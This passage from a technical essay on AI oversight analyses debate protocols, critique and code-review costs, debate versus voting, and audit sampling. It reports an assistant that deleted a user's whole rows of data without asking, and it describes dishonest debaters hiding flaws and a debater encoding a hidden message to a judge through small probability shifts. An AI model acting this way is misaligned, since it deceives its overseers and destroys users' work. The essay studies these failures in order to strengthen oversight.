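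Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could see that the quick test is much easier to check. They were more worried about the physics questions in their experiments, where they could build such arguments for every question they had been studying. The dishonest debater chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, then repeats the process one level down. After many rounds, the debater either is defending a true statement or has collected enough plausible false ones to support almost anything.

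To a judge, an honest argument can look much like a dishonest one. It too can be long, with many steps that all have to hold. Barnes and Christiano drew two honest arguments as trees of sub-claims and had about 30 statements with less than half of each tree filled in. If a dishonest argument has one false step in 1,000, checking one step at random will find nothing wrong 99.9% of the time. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being flawed, which a dishonest critic can also say about a sound argument.

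Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw by searching, or robust enough to be wrong only if it has many flaws. They add that a team with the resources to check every step hardly needs a debate, because both sides can write out their full arguments and a model that imitates a human checker can go through them.

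### Asking for probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025 and corrected in July 2026, Alice still breaks her answer into sub-claims. Bob estimates how likely each is to be true, and how likely they are to be true together, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim on which she thinks his estimate is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim, and when it reaches the last one, the judge compares Bob's estimate with a human judgment. Alice earns more for finding a larger error. The rewards also grow each round, so the final human judgment counts most.

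Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that the overall answer is certainly wrong and that each sub-claim has a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten more sub-claims at the next level, his estimate is off by about one point. So she gains very little by hiding flaws she can't find herself.

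Each debate ends in one human judgment, but Bob's estimates can take a lot of computation. He has to consider every combination of true and false sub-claims, and the bound on his work grows exponentially with their number. Going from five sub-claims per level to ten multiplies that bound by about 65,000. Bob also no longer offers counterarguments, and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists bringing them back as an open problem.

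False arguments lose on average under this protocol, but some true ones lose too. For example, suppose a correct proof has 99 steps that all have to hold. A dishonest Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. He gives each step a 99% chance of being right, which is one percentage point too low, so Alice can earn almost nothing by correcting him. An honest Bob would give the same estimates if the proof did contain a hidden flaw. The protocol rejects both proofs because it can't distinguish the two cases.

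A condition called *stability* rules out such arguments. An argument has stability ρ if changing each sub-claim's probability by up to a small amount changes the conclusion's probability by at most ρ times that amount. The 99-step proof has a ρ of 99. An honest Alice needs only one way of breaking down her answer that keeps ρ low, but for some true answers she may not be able to find one.

The July 2026 correction changed this definition. The original version used conditional probabilities (the chance that one sub-claim is true given the others), which caused an error in the main theorem. The new version uses the probability of each sub-claim alone. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error.

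### How easily the argument tips over

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), by the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen, presents a simpler protocol. Alice again breaks her claim into sub-claims and states which are true. Bob first works out how easily errors in these sub-claims could overturn her conclusion. If it is too easy, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, so he never has to know where the flaw is. The debate continues on that sub-claim, and a human judges the final statement.

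Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a topic, specifically 66, support a statistical assumption. If her claim about the majority is false, at most 49 papers really support the assumption, so at least 17 of her 66 must be misreported. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of catching a lie. With 11 such checks, his chance rises above 95%. But if Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single misreported paper is enough to overturn the majority. Bob would then have only a 2% chance of catching the lie with one random check, and he would have to check all 50 papers to be sure.

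The measure behind this is *fractional block sensitivity*, also written ρ because it is equivalent to stability. Each sub-claim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion weighs at least 1. The smallest possible sum of the weights is ρ. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or about 4. With 50 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1, and ρ is 50. If all 99 papers support the assumption, 50 of them would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, and ρ is only about 2. Bob picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights, so he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one.

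These chances multiply over several levels. Suppose each paper's reliability rests on another 99 sub-claims, and each of those on 99 more. With a ρ of 4 at each of three levels, Bob reaches a false statement at the bottom in at least one of every 4³ = 64 runs on average. Each run ends in one human judgment, so about 190 judgments are enough to catch a lie 95% of the time. Checking every statement at the bottom would take 99³ = 970,299 judgments. The table shows how the average number of runs needed to catch a lie grows with the number of levels.

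| Levels | All 99 support (ρ = 2) | 66 of 99 support (ρ = 4) | 50 of 99 support (ρ = 50) | Statements at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 50 | 99 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 2,500 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 125,000 | 970,299 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 6,250,000 | 96,059,601 |

The amount of judging therefore rises with the size of the argument, but it may rise slowly. With a ρ of 4, an argument with ten times as many statements at the bottom needs only about twice as many runs. With a ρ of 50, it needs about seven times as many. So two questions with equally long arguments can need very different amounts of judging.

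Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. Suppose that even the best way to break down a claim has a sensitivity of at least ρ at each of d levels, and that the statements at the bottom are all different. Any method that is right 95% of the time must query human judgment at least 0.9 × ρ^d times, which is 58 times in the example with 64 runs. In that example, Alice can spread her lies so that each query has at most a 1-in-64 chance of finding one, whatever plan the checker follows.

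This lower bound counts the judge's queries and the honest opponent's together, but the opponent's queries are only predictions of what a human would say, so the bound doesn't rule out the constant number of human judgments in doubly-efficient debate. Li and colleagues note that the older protocol could settle the same argument with one human judgment, but the debaters would need time proportional to the number of statements, 970,299. A team can use fewer human judgments by having the debaters search the whole argument, or less computation by asking humans to judge more randomly chosen statements.

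The new protocol also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. It has a known chance of catching a lie on each question, while the older protocol guarantees only that false arguments lose on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable.

Li and colleagues consider it reasonable to reject sensitive arguments, since nobody should much trust a conclusion that rests on many vague judgments and fails if one is wrong. This is convincing for a survey of scientific papers, but less so for software and contracts, where one bad line or comma can ruin the whole thing. A claim that 1,000 lines of code are all safe has a ρ of 1,000, and one bad line makes it false however the claim is worded. For such work, the author would need other evidence, such as overlapping tests, or the opponent would have to be able to find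 the bad line.

### Fallible judges and debaters

All of these results assume that the judge's verdict on the final statement is reliable. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the assumptions a developer would have to defend before using debate to argue that a system is safe. The paper requires reliable verdicts on the specific questions that humans judge in debates. A judge who does well on ordinary questions might do worse on these, because a dishonest debater has helped to choose them.

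In cross-examination, a longer argument gives a dishonest critic more of the judge's mistakes to choose from. If a judge wrongly rejects one correct step in 10,000, an honest argument of a million steps contains about 100 steps that the judge would reject, and a critic who can predict the judge's mistakes can win by challenging any one of them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether debate can work when the judge is consistently wrong about some questions.

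Random selection makes it harder to exploit particular mistakes, but errors still make the result less reliable. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true statements. In the three-level example, an honest Alice would lose 1% of runs, and a dishonest Alice could lose as few as 2.5%. With a fourth level, a dishonest Alice could lose as few as 1.4%, and it would take thousands of runs to tell the two apart reliably. A deeper argument therefore needs a more accurate judge or many more judgments.

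The debaters also have to be capable. In doubly-efficient debate, they must predict human judgments very accurately, and the honest one must be able to check every step. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, an honest Alice must be able to answer every sub-claim she might be asked about. The debaters must also compete. If both models share a blind spot, or if Bob gains nothing by exposing Alice, nobody will point out Alice's error.

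Debate also requires someone to break the argument into steps that a human can judge. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this is possible for much of what experts know. An expert with long experience of similar cases may be right to be 90% confident, yet be unable to write down an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. A model that has learned from large amounts of data may be in the same position. Debate can check conclusions that follow from explicit reasoning, but it can do little to check those that rest on a pattern the model has learned to recognize.

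A debate can end in the right verdict and still influence the judge in unintended ways. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater can win with true evidence chosen to suggest that maintenance was neglected, a separate question that the judge never asked about.

In the version of doubly-efficient debate with noisy human judgments, Alice states a probability in every round and the judge tolerates small errors. Alice can shift each probability slightly to encode a hidden message. No single shift is large enough for Bob to challenge, and her chance of winning hardly changes. But the information revealed by the transcript grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so longer arguments leave more room for this kind of influence, and with enough rounds the judge could read the whole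 message.

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also challenge the average error over recent rounds. With 100 rounds, he can expose a steady bias about a tenth as large as the smallest he could challenge in a single round. But the judge has to examine all 100 rounds, instead of one, to rule on such a challenge.

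## What critique and debate cost in practice

The simplest way to have one AI model check another is *critique*, in which a model points out flaws in an answer and a person or another model decides whether they are real. A team pays for the tokens the critic reads and writes, for any extra rounds of replies from the generator, and for the time readers spend on false alarms. Readers also lose time on correct criticism that looks wrong. Trębacz, the first author of OpenAI's account of its code reviewer, said in a talk that this had happened several times with comments on Trębacz's own code, and that it took an hour of investigating to see that the reviewer was right. At $100 an hour, that time costs four to seven times the average price of a review by Anthropic's tool.

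### OpenAI's code reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues tested how much computation a reviewer needs. They ran a newer reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, with different token budgets on code in which an earlier AI reviewer had found problems that humans then confirmed. The newer reviewer found a large share of the known serious problems even with a small fraction of the tokens that the generator had used to write the code. They reason that writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong may take only one well-chosen test.

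A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms, so the extra computation did more to save human time than to catch additional bugs. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour and each false alarm takes 15 minutes, a false alarm costs $25. Another $2 of tokens per change would then be just worth buying if it prevented one false alarm in every ten changes, because it would save $2.50 per change.

The reviewer found fewer of the known problems in AI-written code than in human-written code, and its performance on AI-written code fell faster as the budget shrank. This fits the earlier finding that stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to catch. The generator and the reviewer are also the same model, so the reviewer may miss the kinds of mistakes the generator makes. A team that wants to save tokens should probably cut the review budget for human-written changes first.

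The test could count only problems that people already knew about. If the reviewer reported something new when it had more time, a person would have had to check whether it was right. The test also left out any bugs that the earlier reviewer and the humans had all missed, and a large budget may matter most for finding those. The results therefore support a quick first look at every change, but they can't show that a longer look at the hardest code is a waste.

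In everyday use, the reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent wrote entirely by itself. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written changes. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. If each comment takes ten minutes to assess, people spend about 22 minutes assessing comments for each one that leads to a change in AI-written code, and 19 minutes for human-written code. Developers already spend 10% to 15% of their time on code review, according to *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers. In a 40-hour week, assessing 24 to 36 comments at ten minutes each would take up all of that time.

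Trębacz and colleagues take the response rates as a sign that the reviewer remains about as effective on AI-written code. That is plausible, but developers may ignore a correct comment or postpone the fix, and they may act on a comment that does little good. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, reports that adopted AI suggestions increase the size and complexity of the code more than adopted human suggestions do. The next reviewer therefore has more to read.

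The reviewer makes no comment on 64% of the agent's changes, and Trębacz said in the talk that people had already begun to rely on its silence as proof that code is safe. If they stop reading the changes it doesn't comment on, they save time now but let through whatever the reviewer missed.

The price of Anthropic's code review tool depends partly on difficulty. According to the product's documentation, *Code Review*, the cost of a review is based on the size and complexity of the change and the number of suspected problems that need verifying. A change that looks full of errors therefore costs more to check, and no one has to estimate its difficulty beforehand. Teams can also have the tool review a change again after every revision, which multiplies the cost by the number of revisions.

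Developers who run a version of the tool themselves can choose its effort level. At the lowest setting, it reports only the findings it is most confident in. Higher settings cover more but may raise more false alarms. OpenAI's reviewer, by contrast, raised fewer false alarms when it was given more computation. The effect of more computation thus depends on whether the tool uses it to check possible problems or to report more of them.

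Since Anthropic began using the tool on nearly all its own code, the share of changes that get substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. Engineers mark fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. That measure is much less demanding than OpenAI's response rate, because a finding can be correct and still not be worth fixing.

### One critique or a full debate

A debate adds rounds of argument to a critique. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether the extra rounds help. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. The same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, they ran *consultancy*, in which the proposer defends its solution and no critic replies. They used 976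 programming problems, 120 puzzles and five pairs of models.

Judges received a score from 0 to 1 that weights recognizing correct answers and recognizing wrong ones equally, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. Debate beat consultancy by 0.14 to 0.16 with three of the five pairs and made no measurable difference with the other two. In the three pairs where debate helped, the false-accept rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points while the false-reject rate stayed about the same.

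Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message. The judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether or not it saw the later rounds. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant doubled the computation used for consultancy but did not close the gap. For a single verdict on an answer of this size, a team can use one critique and skip the rebuttals.

A critique can also substitute for a better judge. On the programming problems, the judge Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.66 when it saw only the solution and 0.85 when it also saw a critique by the larger Qwen3.5-122B. When Elasky and colleagues used the larger model as the judge, it scored 0.80 without a critique and 0.85 with one. Rewriting the smaller judge's instructions raised its score without a critique from 0.66 to 0.75, nearly half of the critique's benefit at almost no cost. Trying better instructions before paying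 for a critic would be sensible.

In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and its critiques made the judge check less. In the reviewed cases that gpt-oss-20B judged correctly, it did some checking of its own 67% of the time when it saw only the solution. That share fell to 16% when it also saw a critique, as it started to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

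In the successful pairs, the judges scored within 0.03 of the critic, so a team that trusted the critic could use its verdict without a judge. The reason to keep a judge is that a critic might mislead, but these experiments don't test that case because nobody had trained or instructed the critics to deceive.

### Debates with human judges

Human judges cost more than tokens, so the length of a debate matters more when people judge it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had skilled human debaters argue about short stories that the judge had not read. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single expert had an even chance of defending the wrong answer. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Michael and colleagues describe debates as 68% of the length,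 but each round of debate contained more text. Multiplying the average number of rounds by the average text per round suggests that judges read only about 11% less. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage, with 78% accuracy compared with 80% for consultancy.

Newer models are better debaters. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words, so a judge could read the whole debate in about three minutes. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised judges' accuracy on the specific question from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

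Fewer than 100 people judged these debates, too few to show that 57.6% is better than chance. The debates may have done little more than cancel out false beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a smaller gain of 6.9 percentage points on claims about COVID-19, and again no gain from consultancy.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether using more human time on each question helped. In one condition, small groups discussed the debate for three to ten minutes with a coordinator. This did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Taking a majority vote of separate judgments was more useful. Groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 65.3% when more confident judges had more weight. But a vote multiplies the human time needed for judging by the number of judges.

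Using judges' confidence to decide which verdicts to accept takes less work. Of the judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate, 75% were right, compared with 61% of all judges. But judges were that confident in only 28% of their judgments, so a team that accepted only those would still send nearly three-quarters of the questions to an oracle.

Replacing the human judges with models would remove most of the human work, but the effect of debate on accuracy varies widely from model to model. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading the debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5%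 of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. A team would have to test its own AI judge before relying on it.

### Debate compared with a simple vote

Researchers also use the word "debate" for a method that has no judge. Several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. The alternative, a majority vote among independent answers, takes less compute. Which method looks better depends partly on whether the comparison gives both the same number of answers or the same number of tokens.

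Debate and voting are about equally accurate when they use the same number of answers. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared a three-round debate among three agents with a vote among nine independent answers, using 23 small open models. Debate scored 91.2% on school mathematics and voting scored 91.0%. The scores were 76.5% and 76.8% on academic questions, and 78.3% and 80.6% on commonsense questions. Both methods did better than a single answer on all three sets.

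The debates took 1.6 times as long as the vote and used 3.4 times as many tokens. The agents wrote only 6% more than the voters did, so nearly all the extra tokens came from reading one another's answers. Providers usually charge less for tokens a model reads than for tokens it writes. If reading cost a fifth as much as writing, the debates would cost roughly one and a half times as much as the vote.

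In teams of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then stayed flat through the fifth round. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), the accuracy of agents built on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic over five rounds but hardly changed on several other tasks.

The comparison turns against debate when reading counts toward the budget. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, give each agent a window of W tokens for both reading and reasoning. With n agents, a question of q tokens, peer messages of m tokens each and a fixed overhead of c, the room left for reasoning is

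W − q − c − (n − 1)m

Suppose the window is 2,000 tokens, the question takes 150, the overhead is 50 and each message from another agent takes 250. An agent in a group of three has 1,300 tokens left for reasoning, and an agent in a group of six has 550. If a hard question needs 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the group of three could answer it but the group of six will fail. Nguyen and colleagues compared voting and debate in 980 combinations of window and group size. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of them, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. Voting's lead was largest in small windows and nearly vanished in large ones.

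Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave each system the same number of tokens for reasoning about questions that require several facts. They did not count the tokens used for reading, yet debate led only with 100 reasoning tokens, 37% to 29%, which is too few for either method to reason usefully. With 500 tokens, a single agent averaged 39% and debate 38%. They expect several agents to become competitive when a single model makes poor use of a long or cluttered text.

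*Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how results vary with difficulty. It compares a vote among 16 answers with debates that produced at most 16. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, for eight agents and two rounds, on MATH500, a subset of MATH, and on AIME, a much harder competition.

| Model | MATH500, vote | MATH500, debate | AIME, vote | AIME, debate |
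|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5 | 59.1 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.1 | 72.0 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3 | 80.2 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.1 | 82.3 | 20.6 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 79.2 | 16.7 | 13.3 |

Debate did slightly better than voting on the hard problems with the three smallest models, and worse with GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents may recognize a rare correct answer when they read it, whereas a vote would miss it. But each gain amounts to only about one of the 60 AIME problems in this test, or 1.7 percentage points. The debates also involved far more reading. If each answer has 500 tokens, writing 16 answers takes 8,000 tokens, and having eight agents read eight answers each adds another 32,000.

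*MADIAVE* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for debate in the practical task of inferring facts about a product that its listing doesn't state. When each method used ten calls to GPT-4o, debate was right 87.9% of the time and voting 86.7%, and the difference was larger on harder cases. The two methods again had the same number of calls but not necessarily the same number of tokens, and the debates took longer.

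Even if debate helps on some hard questions, a team has to know which ones. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate beats voting only slightly on average, because its gains on some questions are mostly offset by losses on others. Statistics from three initial votes could identify questions where debate would do no harm, but not those where it would help. Without a better way to identify the questions where debate helps, taking more votes is usually the safer choice.

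### Measured costs and the theory

In theory, a debate can keep the judge's work nearly constant as the question gets harder. Most of these experiments kept it constant by setting limits on the debate. Carro and colleagues capped each turn at 100 words, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which applies debate to training, caps each response at 150 words, excluding hidden reasoning. Under such a limit, a harder question can't take much longer to judge, so any added difficulty has to reduce accuracy instead. Michael and colleagues let judges ask for more rounds at a small penalty to their score, but they chose only hard questions, so their results can't show whether easy ones would have needed fewer rounds.

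The amount of computation can vary with the task. Anthropic's reviewer uses more on large and complex changes. Yang and colleagues ended a debate as soon as all the agents agreed, so questions that divided the agents took more rounds. Neither source reports how fast the amount of computation rises.

The experiments also differ from the theory in what the judge reads. In the theorems, the judge rules on one disputed step without reading the rest of the argument. Elasky and colleagues' judges saw the full problem and solution, and Carro and colleagues' judges read the whole debate. When the judge can already see everything, further rounds have little left to narrow down. The finding that rebuttals add almost nothing is therefore good evidence about short answers but weak evidence about a 100,000-line code change.

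The people in these debates also fell short of the theory's assumptions. Michael and colleagues examined the debates that ended in a wrong verdict. In 46% of them, the honest debater did not use important evidence, and in 38% the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. In 25%, the judge stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. Stopping that early saves reading, but it can leave a lie from the first round unanswered.

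No experiment described here holds the critic and judge fixed and compares how many minutes of human judging, or tokens of critique, easy and hard questions need to reach the same accuracy. OpenAI's budget test comes closest, but it groups code by whether an AI or a human wrote it, not by difficulty. Elasky and colleagues' programming problems would suit this comparison because a program can confirm every verdict. Researchers could group the problems by how often the proposer solves them, vary the critic's token budget within each group, and record the budget each group needs to reach a fixed false-accept rate.

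## Checking a random sample

Critique and debate use resources on every answer they cover. An *audit* thoroughly checks a sample of answers and leaves the rest unchecked. Teams use audits to estimate how often answers are wrong, to find rare failures, and to deter a generator, or the company that runs it, from cheating. A team that can make 1,000 checks should choose its sample differently for each purpose, and the share of checks given to hard questions will vary greatly.

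### Finding a rare fault

Suppose a share p of answers has a certain fault, and an auditor picks answers at random. Each pick misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so n picks all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one faulty answer is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects a fraction p of answers, the auditor needs ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) checks, or about 3/p when p is small. A fault in one answer per hundred takes about 300 checks to find, and a fault in one per 10,000 takes about 30,000. At ten minutes each, 30,000 checks take 5,000 hours, more than two years of one person's work. A team that stopped after 1,000 checks would have less than a 10% chance of seeing the rarer fault.

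The same formula shows what a team can conclude from an audit that finds no faults. By the rule of three, if n random checks find no faults, the team can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. After 300 clean checks it can rule out a rate above 1%, but not one of 0.5%. Lijo requires 352 clean drafts before a team stops checking, which corresponds to an upper limit of about 0.85%. If the sample contains one faulty answer, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

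These numbers assume that the auditor recognizes the fault on sight. If the auditor recognizes it only with probability d, they need about 3/(pd) checks. *IMMACULATE* (2026) applies this to companies that sell access to an AI model and might secretly run something other than what they promised. In its example, the company cheats on 10% of requests, and the test raises no false alarms but detects only 1% of the cheating. Each random check then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the company, and about 3,000 checks expose it with 95% probability. That number is the same whether the company handles a million requests a day or a billion, so the checking work per request becomes negligible for a large service.

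*More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026), a study of audits of AI-written texts, seems to recommend the opposite, advising libraries and archives either to check more when a text contains more claims or to limit the text's length. The opposing recommendations are both right because one applies to detecting a given error rate and the other to finding a single error. If 2% of the claims are wrong, ten random checks have about an 18% chance of finding an error in a text with 500 claims, and almost the same chance in one with 50,000. If exactly one claim is wrong, ten checks have a 2% chance of finding it in the shorter text and a 0.02% chance in the longer one. Finding a single error with 95% probability requires checking 95% of the claims.

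Sampling can therefore show with little checking whether a system often makes mistakes, but it is a poor way to certify one contract or program in which a single error would be serious. Some forms of debate check random sub-claims, which avoids this problem only for arguments that need many false statements to reach a false conclusion. *More Claims, Less Evidence* also assumes in its experiments that the auditor judges every sampled claim correctly. Real reviewers miss errors, so they would need larger samples.

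### Estimating an error rate

Suppose a system has given 90,000 easy answers, 1% of them wrong, and 10,000 hard ones, 30% of them wrong. Overall, 3.9% of the answers are wrong. A team could estimate this error rate by checking 1,000 answers picked at random from all 100,000, and its estimate would usually be within 1.2 percentage points of the truth. Halving that margin would take four times as many checks.

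About 900 of those 1,000 checks would go to easy answers, nearly all of which are right. The team can get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by sampling the two groups separately. Under *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, the number of checks in each group is proportional to

N × σ / √c

Here N is the number of answers in the group, σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts and c is the cost of one check. When each verdict is either "right" or "wrong", σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's error rate. σ is largest when half the answers are wrong and zero when all are right or all are wrong.

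As with the budget rule, time is best split so that another minute would add the same benefit in either group, but here the benefit is a more precise estimate. Doubling a group's sample cuts the value of the next check to a quarter, which is why the formula uses the square root of the cost.

In the example, σ is 0.099 for easy answers and 0.458 for hard ones. Multiplying each σ by the size of its group gives about 8,955 and 4,583, so hard answers should get 34% of the checks if all checks take the same time. If a hard answer takes nine times as long to check, the figure for hard answers falls to a third, or 1,528. Hard answers then get 15% of the checks but take up 61% of the checking time. The table shows both cases for a budget of 1,000 minutes, with one minute for each easy check.

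| | Easy answers checked | Hard answers checked | Time spent on hard answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard check takes 1 minute | 662 | 338 | 34% |
| Hard check takes 9 minutes | 394 | 67 | 61% |

If a check costs the same in each group, the estimate is usually within 0.8 percentage points of the truth. Matching that precision without the grouping would take about 2,000 checks. The team has to guess the two error rates to use the formula, but a rough guess is good enough. Giving each group 500 checks would be nearly as precise.

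A team that wants to find and correct errors should instead concentrate on hard answers, which contain 77% of the errors. Checking 1,000 of them would find about 300 errors, compared with about 108 for the Neyman sample and about 39 for a random sample of all answers. Even when checking a hard answer takes nine minutes, it finds more than three times as many errors per minute as checking an easy one. But a team that checked only hard answers wouldn't notice if the error rate on easy ones doubled.

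Neyman allocation assigns more checks to groups where it is hard to predict whether an answer is right, which are not always the groups with the hardest questions. If 99% of the hard answers were wrong, their σ would equal that of the easy answers. They would then get only 10% of the checks if every check took the same effort, because the team could already predict that almost any hard answer would be wrong.

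If the team samples easy and hard answers at different rates, it can't use the raw share of errors as its estimate. Suppose the 662 easy checks find 7 errors and the 338 hard checks find 101. The raw share is 10.8%, nearly three times the true rate, because hard answers make up a larger share of the sample than of the full set. To correct this, the team applies each group's error rate to the whole group, so each easy check represents about 136 answers and each hard check about 30. That gives about 952 wrong answers among the 90,000 easy ones and 2,988 among the 10,000 hard ones, or 3.9% overall.

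Reweighting also makes audits less sensitive than cascades to poor estimates of difficulty. In a cascade, a poor estimate lets wrong answers through. An audit that uses the same estimate to form its groups gives a less precise result, but one that is still right on average because every answer had a known chance of selection.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tests grouping by the model's own confidence. It uses ten model runs on 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and eight runs on 1,000 questions from MMMU-Pro, which also includes images. The right answers are known, so the study can simulate a team that sees only some of them. It draws 5,000 random samples at each of five audit budgets and compares the resulting estimates with the true accuracy. It also has each of eight models judge the other seven, to see how far AI verdicts can reduce the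 number of human verdicts.

Teams often watch an estimate as the verdicts come in and stop when it looks precise enough, which makes them overconfident. An ordinary 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time if the team fixes the sample size beforehand, but if the team looks at ten evenly spaced points, at least one of the ten intervals will miss it about 19% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that remain valid whenever the team stops. An AI model labels all the items, and humans audit some of them. The experiments use about 500, 1,000 and 1,500 human labels, which cover 5%, 10% and 15% of the items. Tests on real data, including people's preferences between chatbots' answers, use a single AI judge and human labels for about 20% of the items.

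### Choosing which conversations to examine

When failures are rare, most checks in even the best random sample find none, so companies look for signs of where the failures are. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses the reactions of ChatGPT users whose settings allow it. AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then assess whether the assistant did something wrong that might have caused it. These conversations are roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

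Some of the failures would have been hard to find any other way. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request could have meant either a few cells or whole rows, and the assistant wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking or making a backup. A reviewer who saw only the request and the code might well have approved it, but the user came back annoyed that all their data was gone. The user had in effect done the hard part of the checking, so the AI judge only had to read the complaint.

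A doubled rate is still a modest gain. For a fault that occurs in one conversation per 10,000, it would mean about 15,000 checks to find an example instead of 30,000. The method also depends on users reacting. Sheahan reports that the judges found some problems that users seemed not to notice, but the judges were looking in conversations that had gone badly for some reason. The method may miss a voter who gets the wrong registration deadline, thanks the chatbot and leaves.

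OpenAI also introduced LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively), which combines reasoning models with logistic classifiers to select the data most worth evaluating for safety. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and a logistic classifier is a simple program that turns such a list into a probability. The name suggests a loop in which a reasoning model judges some conversations, the classifier is trained on those judgments to find others that look suspicious, and the reasoning model examines those next.

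The potential savings are large because a classifier can score millions of conversations at very little cost. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 has a fault, and half of the faulty ones are among the 1% that the classifier ranks highest. Within that 1%, one conversation in 200 is faulty, and about 600 checks are enough to find an example. But the classifier may learn to find more of the kinds of fault the team has already found, and rank a new kind near the bottom because it looks nothing like them.

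A team should keep part of its budget for a purely random sample. Without one, it can't estimate the overall error rate. Reweighting can correct for a sample that favors suspicious conversations only if every conversation had some chance of being selected.

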